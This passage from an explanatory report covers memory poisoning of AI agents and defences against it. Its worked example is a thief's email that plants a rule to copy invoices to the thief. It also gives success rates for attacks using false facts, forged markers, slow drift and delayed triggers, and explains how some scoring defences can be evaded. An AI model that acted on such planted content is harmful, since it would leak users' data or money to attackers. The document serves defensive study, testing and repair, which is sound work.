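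The adapted attack was weaker than the original in some cases, such as against Sonnet with plain rules. It was only one attempt to get round the defences, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

How well marking works also depends on where the attacker puts the text. Kimi's low rates in the table come from attacks at the end of a document. In another test, which used an adapted attack with forged markers, Kimi saved 3% of the behavioural goals when the text was at the end, but 53–61% when it was inside the document. GPT-5.5 saved at most 8% wherever the text was.

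Another drawback of the optimised rules is that the user gets no warning about the document, because the rules tell the model to answer the user's question without mentioning the injection. Rules in the context can also lose their effect during a long conversation, although the application can repeat them.

### Filters that look for attacks

A developer can use a separate program to filter outside text before it reaches the model. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source filters, which missed most attacks when the text first arrived. They also tested whether the filters would catch the stored text when it returned in a later session, counting only the attacks that had reached that stage.

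| Filter | Detected on arrival | Detected on return |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0% | 0.4% |

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a scanner that did far better. They asked the open model Gemma 4 26B to read documents and point out any planted instructions. It detected at least 99.9% of them and never flagged a clean document. In about 96–98% of cases, it also located the beginning and end of the planted text, so the application could remove only that passage.

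The two studies used different attacks, which probably explains much of the gap. One study tested the scanner on 20 standard kinds of injection, such as hidden comments, fake tool calls and familiar jailbreaks, without adapting them to the scanner. Many of the attacks in the other study planted false facts, which need not contain instructions.

Torres and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a filter by asking it to look for prompt injections in their emails. It caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained specifically to detect injections, caught neither kind. David C argues more generally that lists of forbidden phrases are unreliable because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

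Another kind of detector examines a model's internal activity as it processes text. In tests on six open models, Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 125 documents, with and without injections. The best classifiers scored a document with an injection higher than a clean one more than 95% of the time. Like activation capping, this method needs access to the model's internals.

### One poisoned email and five safeguards

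David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that limit what the application can do without relying on a language model. Suppose the business owner's assistant has received the thief's email, with its line about sending copies of invoices to a certain address. Five changes to the application would affect this attack in different ways.

An application can save a preference with a **provenance label** recording that it came from a supplier's email and that the owner never authorised it. If the preference would later add a recipient when the owner bills a customer, ordinary software can check the label and either block the extra copy or ask the owner. The software has to attach the label itself, because a model could get the source wrong. The label also has to survive when the application summarises or merges memories.

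*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) uses labels of origin in a defence called SENTINEL, which also looks for forged records of an agent's reasoning. As with taint tracking, the accountant's email and the thief's would carry the same label, so only the owner's authorisation distinguishes them.

**Separate stores for facts and rules.** The application keeps a list of standing rules that only the owner can change, and treats everything else in memory as information. The thief's line might go into memory as something a supplier wrote, but it couldn't become a rule about invoices. The thief could instead state a false fact, such as a new email address for the accountant. This would probably work better, because false facts succeeded about twice as often as attempts to change actions in tests by Xie and colleagues. Facts that decide where money or documents go therefore need the same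 protection as rules.

Before saving the preference, the application shows the owner the exact address and where it came from, and asks her to confirm. This gives her a good chance to stop the attack, provided that ordinary software displays the request and records her answer. In the defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, confirmation was only a line in the model's instructions, so the model had to judge whether the user had agreed. Rehberger's attack on Gemini shows how this can fail, because it made the user's answer to a harmless question look like consent.

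If the owner's colleagues use the same assistant, giving each user a separate memory store keeps the false preference out of the colleagues' sessions. This does not protect the owner, whose assistant read the email. A team that wants to share some memories could also clean them before storing them, although cleaning worked poorly when the memories contained code.

**Information-flow control**, like taint tracking, follows data through a program and restricts where it can go. The best-known version for language models is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models. The first receives the owner's request but not the email, and writes a short program for the task. The second reads the email and extracts what the program needs, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and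 checks policies before every tool call.

If the owner asks the assistant to reply to the supplier, the first model's program might fetch the email, extract the question and draft an answer. No step in that program saves a preference, and the second model can't add steps, so the thief's line never reaches memory.

Information from the email might still enter memory if the owner asks the assistant to save the supplier's contact details. The application then has to store the label with the details and restore it in every later session, or the protection ends with the first session. If it keeps the label, a policy could require every invoice recipient to come from the owner or the customer's record. Someone has to write these policies, and a vague request, such as "do whatever this email asks", is hard to plan without reading the email. A false statement in a document can also still make an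 answer wrong under CaMeL if it doesn't lead to a forbidden tool call.

David C also describes a simpler rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. The supplier isn't allowed to edit the owner's preferences, so a model reading the supplier's email can't edit them either. To cover stored injections, the application would have to apply the rule again whenever something derived from the email returned to the context. Like a permission that expires when a task ends, this rule limits what the model can do and doesn't require judging the text.

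### AM-Sentry scores memories before saving and using them

Torres and colleagues designed a defence, AM-Sentry, for the office assistants they had attacked with false emails. It has a policy for what to save and a screen for what to retrieve. The policy comes in three levels. At the first, a model simply decides whether a possible memory would be useful. At the second, the model scores the memory from 0 to 1 on four points, and a fixed calculation makes the decision:

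usefulness = 0.6 × future value + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The application saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0.1 for a contact detail. The origin score is 1.0 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

If the model classes the thief's line as an instruction in an untrusted email, its risk is 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the application rejects it. But if the thief sends a false address for the accountant, the model may class it as a contact detail, with a risk of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Its usefulness could be as high as 0.6 even with no trust in the sender, so the application would save it. An instruction from a client's account has a risk of 0.5, which is also low enough for the application to save it, so a thief who broke into that account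 could get an instruction saved.

This helps explain why the second level let through most of the attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let through 70–84% of them, depending on the memory system.

At the third level, a model uses a seven-point checklist to reject any memory that seems able to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. On average, this level admitted 15% of the attacks with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had difficulty applying the checklist.

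When the application retrieves memories, the screen removes those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain commands from an untrusted source. With both parts in use at the strictest level, the average end-to-end rate was below 12% for each of the three stronger models and 20% for Llama. Without a defence, the average activation rate was about 60%. The attackers didn't adapt to AM-Sentry, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition, so these results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

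Other systems score memories before saving them. *MemSentry* (2026) describes one called MIVL, which compares new memories with existing ones and can quarantine suspicious ones. Quarantine may suit cases like the accountant's address, where the application can't tell from the text whether to trust the memory, but the owner can judge.

### What SMSR guarantees

Sharma's SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) defends an agent that answers questions from a shared memory. Unlike the defences above, it offers a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed, though this limit depends on several assumptions. Its two parts deal with different attackers.

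In the first part of the defence, a trusted server signs each memory the agent saves, using a secret key to calculate a signature from the text, the session and the time. The application later ignores any memory without a valid signature. This stopped every attack in which someone wrote directly to the database. Without a defence, 93–100% of those attacks had succeeded.

Signing saved entries doesn't help if the agent reads an attacker's email and saves a false preference itself, because the server signs that entry like any other. The signature shows that the entry came through the approved software, not that it is true or that the owner wanted it.

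The second part limits the effect of false entries that have valid signatures. For each question, the application finds the 20 most relevant entries and draws 5 of them at random, and the model answers using only those 5. The application repeats this five times with new draws, and another model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The most common label determines which answer the user sees.

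If t of the m relevant entries are false and the application draws k, the chance that a draw contains no false entry is:

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With one false entry among 20 and draws of 5, p is 0.75, so each draw has a 25% chance of including the false entry. In the worst case, the model always believes the entry when it sees it. The attack then succeeds if at least three of the five draws include it:

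10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

In 450 trials with one planted entry, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, which is within the limit. Sharma also tested the more realistic attack in which a user gets the agent itself to write the false policy. SMSR reduced that attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the attacker gets more entries into memory. The limit rises to 40.2% for two false entries among the 20 and to 68.4% for three. To keep it at about 10%, the application would need 39 relevant entries for two false ones and 57 for three. Memory also has to contain enough genuine entries, since the limit is 41.5% with only ten genuine entries and one false one.

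The limit depends on two less obvious conditions. The proof assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five labels to win, but each label can be malicious, correct or neither, so two could be malicious, two correct and one neither. The limit holds only if the application never settles such a tie in the attacker's favour. The labelling model must also recognise malicious answers. Each of Sharma's test questions came with a correct answer and a malicious one, but a company usually wouldn't have these answers.

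Random draws can also exclude true information. If only one of the 20 entries contains the accountant's real address, that entry too will appear in most of the draws only about 10% of the time. SMSR is therefore better suited to a policy repeated in many memories than to a detail the owner mentioned once.

An alternative called A-MemGuard looks for memories that lead to a different conclusion from the rest. Sharma built a similar defence, which compares the model's answers with and without memory and ignores the memory if they differ. It reduced the same attack to 3.8%. However, the questions were about an invented company's policies, which the model couldn't know without memory, so the check would presumably reject true policies too. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds enough matching false entries to form the majority.

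### Costs to users and developers

These defences can cause problems even when nobody attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether their rules stopped models from saving things that users wanted saved. Each model received 70 direct requests under each set of rules and saved something for at least 98.6% of them. Across all the tests, the saved text matched the request 95.1% of the time. They didn't report the same test without a defence, so some of the mismatches may have other causes. None of the requests involved a document, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user asks a model to remember something from one, such as the address in an email.

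AM-Sentry also made the agent only slightly less useful. The researchers tested recall and tool use after a simulated working week. One measure scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the correct ones. With the A-MEM memory system, this score fell by 0.01–0.04 in the worst-affected set-ups. However, the stricter policy requires up to two extra model calls for each possible memory, and the screen adds more processing when the agent retrieves a memory.

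SMSR requires ten model calls per question instead of one, though Sharma estimates that making the calls in parallel would only about double the delay. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, but this is a difference of one question out of 20 if the 80 test questions were divided equally among the four set-ups.

The signatures may have a larger drawback. Sharma recommends changing the secret key every 30–90 days, which invalidates all older memories. The application could sign them again, but that would also renew any false ones.

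Asking users to confirm every memory takes their time, and they will probably start approving requests without reading them, as many users of coding agents do. Provenance labels can reduce the number of requests by letting the application ask only when outside text is about to become a rule or change something important, though someone still has to decide what counts as important.

### Can filtering ever be enough?

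Xie and colleagues argue that an application can't prevent stored injections by checking one interaction at a time. A filter on the first session has no information about what the text will later affect, and it may have none about who authorised it.

Sharma argues in a related theorem that if a filter follows fixed rules and judges only the content of a memory and the user's question, a sufficiently capable attacker can always write a false memory that passes. The theorem is too broad as stated, because a filter that rejects everything would block every false memory. But a useful filter has to accept ordinary statements of company policy, and a false policy can look exactly like a true one.

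One can accept all of this and still use filters. The end-to-end rate is a product of several stages, so a defence can help without stopping every attack at any one of them. PIGuard, the best of the four filters, detected 14.8% of attacks on arrival and 36.2% on return. If those detections were independent, using it at both points would reduce the average end-to-end rate in Xie and colleagues' tests from 41.9% to:

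41.9% × (1 − 0.148) × (1 − 0.362) ≈ 22.8%

Applying a weak filter twice would, in theory, nearly halve the attack success rate. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the filter is likely to miss the same kinds of text both times.

Defences can also work better together than their separate effects would predict. For GPT-5.4, the write rate was 96.8% with plain rules and 69.6% with marking. Using both reduced it to 16.0%, compared with about 68% if the two had acted independently. For DeepSeek, the measured rate with both was 68.2%, close to the 73% predicted by the same calculation. A developer therefore has to test the combination on the model the application will use.

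A low success rate per attempt may still be too high if the attacker can try again. Suppose each email has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 20 emails, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single saved preference could then affect invoices for months. Limits on how much one sender can add to memory would help, as would logs that show repeated failures. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers often need several attempts to refine an attack.

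For some harms, the application can add a final check that doesn't depend on the text. The list of approved invoice addresses, for example, stops the thief however many false preferences are in memory. The false preference about coffee machines harms the user by changing a recommendation, and there is no such list for it. The application can show the user which memory it used and where that memory came from, but it still depends on filters and the model's judgement to keep false memories out.

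## Testing for corrupted state and removing it

Some false memories will get past any safeguard, so a developer also needs ways to find and repair corrupted state. A test that only checks the assistant's reply to a poisoned document can miss the corruption. The business owner's assistant would pass such a test because it handles the supplier's email correctly. It first acts harmfully a week later, in a session in which it never opens the email.

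### What a single check can miss

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that reads hidden text in a customer's PDF receipt. The agent replies normally but stores a rule to approve certain refunds without checks. Six weeks later, it retrieves the rule and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. An investigator would need logs from both sessions to connect the refund to the PDF, because the first log would contain the hidden text and the memory write, and the later one would contain the refund. The survey slightly overstates this difficulty when it says that no single session contains evidence of the attack.

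A correct answer doesn't show that memory is clean either, because models often ignore a false memory without mentioning it. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 agent tests per model with a false memory in the context. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not act on the memory in 94 tests, but it openly refused in only one of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act on it in 134 tests and openly refused in 49 of those. An ignored memory stays in storage, and a later request may make it relevant.

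The choice of task also affects the result. Across the six models, agents acted on the false memory in 27 of 30 server-administration tests but only 5 of 54 social-media tests. A developer who tried only social-media tasks might conclude that the agent was safe.

### Slow drift and delayed triggers

In an article in Stuff, first published in The Conversation, a computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary describe their study of how attacks develop over time. They examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory. They name four types of attack without defining them. The names suggest that chain poisoning works through linked steps, policy rewriting changes an agent's stored rules, backdoor triggering waits for a particular condition, and slow drift changes behaviour gradually.

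The researchers tracked the agents' behaviour through each sequence instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks that judged each step separately, until their effects appeared in later interactions. A backdoor may produce nothing unusual to detect until its trigger condition occurs. In slow drift, each step can look normal compared with the previous one, even when the agent has moved far from where it started.

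The apparent risk of some attacks also rose and then fell before they succeeded, so a falling risk score doesn't mean an attack is over. The article gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often step-by-step checks fail or how much checking several steps together would help.

One way to look for slow drift is to add up weak signs of trouble with a cumulative sum (CUSUM):

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

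Here xₜ is a detector's suspicion score for event t, k is an allowance for normal scores, and the system raises an alarm when the total S passes a limit. Suppose a single event must score 0.8 to raise an alarm, harmless events score 0.3, and k is 0.4. Ten events that score 0.5 each would bring the total to 1.0, although none would raise an alarm alone. But if the attacker's events also score 0.3, the total stays at zero however long the attack lasts.

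Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, found that accumulating a detector's scores helped in one set of tests but failed in another. When agents leaked a code repository, accumulated scores ranked an attack above a harmless comparison in about 71% of pairs, compared with 42% for the highest single score. That result comes from only four attacks and six harmless comparisons. On a broader set of actions, accumulated scores ranked the attack higher in 17% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, because the detector scored attacks and harmless actions alike.

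*Temporal Context Awareness* (Kulkarni and Namer, 2025) proposes a related defence that tracks changes in meaning and apparent intention across a conversation. The results are preliminary and don't cover memories that return in a later session.

### A test that spans several sessions

A sound test compares two copies of an application that differ only in whether they have read the attacker's text:

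1. Give both copies the same model, instructions and stored state. Then give them the same task and document, with the attacker's text only in the exposed copy's document.
2. End the session and remove the transcript and the document from both copies.
3. Run several unrelated sessions.
4. Make some requests related to the planted text and some unrelated ones, starting each from the same saved memory.
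5. Repeat the whole test many times.

The effect of the attack is the difference between the two copies:

effect = P(harm | exposed) − P(harm | clean)

P is the share of runs in which the harmful behaviour occurs. The clean copy shows how often the model misbehaves without the attack. Without this comparison, a developer may blame the model and retrain it while the false memory stays in place.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) uses four isolated sessions. The first plants the instruction, the next two are harmless, and the fourth triggers it. If the agent could still read the first session's history, the test would measure ordinary prompt injection in a long context.

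A developer should test more than one delay between planting false content and asking about it. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), which tests attacks on the memory of agents that handle images, placed zero, three or six harmless turns between the attack and the later question. One memory system, NGMemory, retrieved the planted content nearly every time at all three delays. On another, UniversalRAG, one version of the attack succeeded 65% of the time with no turns in between, 45% with three and 75% with six. The paper describes this as a steady increase, but the rate fell before it rose. Chance may explain some of the change, since every figure is a multiple of five and may come from only about 20 trials.

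The test should also cover new and established users. A long history of ordinary conversations reduced the attacks' success in MemoryDojo, but existing memories can have the opposite effect. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues with a separate memory manager, Gemini wrote behavioural goals to memory 19% of the time when there were no existing memories and 39% of the time when there were. The researchers could not establish why.

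Tests need to be repeated because two runs of the same test can take different paths. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, a model playing the attacker writes each message in response to what has happened so far. Even with a fixed attack text, the agent may act differently on each try. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never succeeding in 20 independent runs (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

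### Detection as the model reads

Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to detect planted text from a model's activations, which they averaged over the document and compressed into fewer numbers. The strongest signals came from the models' middle and later layers.

The best single-layer probes had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.93–0.99, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

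A probe trained on one model did not work on another without careful alignment. When the researchers only compressed both models' activations in a shared way, the AUROC was 0.48–0.54, about the same as guessing. They then used a method called orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best matches one set of activations to another:

minimise ‖AQ − B‖, where QᵀQ = I

Using a rotation to align the two models' activations raised the transferred probe's AUROC to 0.74–0.85 for nearly all pairs of models, compared with 0.77–0.88 for probes trained directly on the second model. The directly trained probes scored below the main reported range of 0.93–0.99, probably because the transfer test used a different kind of probe. A developer who changes models would have to align the probe or train a new one.

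The researchers also measured how much attention the models gave to the planted text (the weight it had in their calculations). On every vulnerable model, the text received more attention in successful attacks than in failed ones. But GPT-OSS-20B also gave the text some attention and never saved the false memory, so attention alone would be a poor way to detect attacks.

The document scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tested reads only the text, so it doesn't need a model's activations. Both methods look for an attack in an incoming document. They may be much less useful for checking stored memories, because a saved sentence about a favourite brand doesn't contain the instruction to save it.

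### How a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 documents a month and 10 of them are poisoned. The share of alarms that are real is:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of documents that are poisoned (0.01%), d is the share of poisoned documents the detector catches, and f is the share of clean documents it flags by mistake. The table's values depend on the assumption that the detector's scores for clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width.

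| AUROC | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1,000 (1%) | About 4 of 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 (1%) | About 8 of 10 | 0.8% |
| 0.99, with a stricter threshold | 100 (0.1%) | About 6 of 10 | 5.5% |

At the first threshold, more than 99% of even the better detector's alarms are false. The stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses about 40% of attacks.

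The document scanner flagged no clean documents, but a test can't rule out rare mistakes. If a detector flags none of 1,000 clean documents, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In this example, that rate would mean 300 false alarms a month and at most 10 correct ones.

The response to an alarm should therefore disrupt little and be easy to undo. An application could stop a flagged document from changing memory while still answering the user's question about it. If it deleted every memory connected with a flagged document, it would mostly delete good ones.

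### Finding the first bad write

Suppose the business owner discovers in May that a stranger has been receiving copies of her invoices since March. An investigator should stop the assistant from sending anything and copy its memory, logs and settings before anyone changes them. Deleting the false preference first could destroy the record of when it appeared.

If the logs don't identify the responsible memory, the investigator can remove one entry at a time and repeat the harmful request. The effect of entry i is:

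cᵢ = P(harm | M) − P(harm | M without i)

M is the set of memories the application retrieved. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that each test of removing a memory requires a full replay of the agent's work. With 20 retrieved memories and 20 runs for each, the investigator would need 400 replays.

This method can also miss the cause when several entries support the same behaviour. If the assistant has both the false preference and its own record of sending an earlier copy to the thief, either may be enough to make it send another. In that case, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. The investigator would have to remove related entries together.

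*MemAudit* (2026) combines tests of this kind with a search for structurally unusual entries to rank memories for removal after someone has noticed harm. It made attacks substantially less successful against a question-answering agent and an agent that carries out longer interactive tasks.

Tool logs can provide a faster clue. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that for attacks on certain agents to succeed, the agent had to look up a fact in memory before sending an email. Logs show this sequence only if the agent retrieves the fact through a memory tool, not if the application loads memories automatically. A legitimate email to the owner's accountant could produce the same sequence, so the investigator would still have to check the recipient's address.

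A separate log of an agent's actions can show which of its memories about those actions are false. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied forged entries claiming that an agent had already completed a safety step. Reworded forgeries worked 98–100% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 44% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Their defence lets the agent skip the step only if the log confirms that it happened, and an attacker who can edit memory can't add to the log. The log can't verify other kinds of claims, such as whether an accountant has changed address.

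Once investigators find the first bad write, they have to trace what came from it. They can list the later sessions in which the application retrieved the entry, then examine every memory, summary, file and skill that those sessions produced. Some of these items will be harmless. Searching only for the original wording can miss affected entries, because the software that writes memories may paraphrase it, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* notes. If the application kept no retrieval logs, everything it wrote after the first bad entry is suspect.

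### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting the entry that a user can see may leave other material that has the same effect.

| What may remain | How it can cause harm again |
|---|---|
| The original email or document | The agent reads it again and saves a new memory |
| Saved conversations | The application searches them or uses them to build new memories |
| Summaries | They repeat the false claim in different words |
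| Records of later work, skills and code | The agent treats its own past behaviour as an example |
| Settings and stored approvals | The surrounding software applies them without consulting memory |
| Caches and search indexes | They may keep separate copies until the application refreshes them |

Copilot lets users view and delete saved memories, but in ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from.

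*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, compares ways to repair a store containing 30 false entries. It scores each method by:

recovery = [2ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

ER is the share of false entries that the method removes, UR is the share of useful memory that it keeps, and RR measures how well it prevents the false entries from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. If a hypothetical repair removes 80% of the false entries and keeps 90% of the useful memory, the part of the score that combines ER and UR is about 0.85. If RR is 0.5, the final score is about 0.42.

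Deleting entries from untrusted sources, which requires provenance labels, scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. It removed four of the five kinds of false entry, all except the entangled kind. Content detectors from OWASP scored only 0.036 because they look for signs of injection and leaked secrets, while the false entries were plausible statements. The comparison used *memorywire*'s own reference store, so the ranking could change in a larger or messier one.

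*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) takes a more gradual approach to false memories mixed with useful ones. Its system, DREAM, uses weak prompts to expose suspicious entries, then reduces their influence over time while reinforcing useful ones. This could leave time to correct a mistake, but a false invoice address might still have some influence in the meantime.

### Restoring an earlier state

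Restoring a backup from before the first bad write removes the false memory and everything derived from it. If the assistant saved the false preference on 3 March and the owner discovers it on 20 May, the backup from 2 March is safe to restore. But this also deletes eleven weeks of legitimate memories, such as those about new customers and changed prices, and may bring back personal information that the owner deleted in April.

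A developer can recover some of this if the application has kept records of its sessions. Yang and colleagues, in their work on MemoryDojo, write each memory update as:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The developer can restore the backup of the memory and rerun the later updates from the session records, leaving out the attacker's text. But the records of later sessions also include copies of invoices sent to the attacker, and the developer has to remove those too. If a language model writes the memories, rerunning the updates may also produce memories that differ from the old ones.

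Restoring memory doesn't cancel permissions or undo actions outside the application, so the thief will still have the invoices that the assistant already sent. The developer should revoke approvals that the agent obtained while the false memory was active, replace any exposed passwords or keys, and check settings separately.

The repaired assistant then needs the same multi-session test as before, including requests to bill customers after several unrelated sessions. Testers should remove the original email for some runs, to check for surviving copies, and restore it to the mailbox for others, to check whether the assistant saves the preference again. Even 29 runs without a harmful result would not prove that the repair worked. If a surviving entry affected one invoice in 20, it would have about a 23% chance of going undetected in all 29 runs (0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23).
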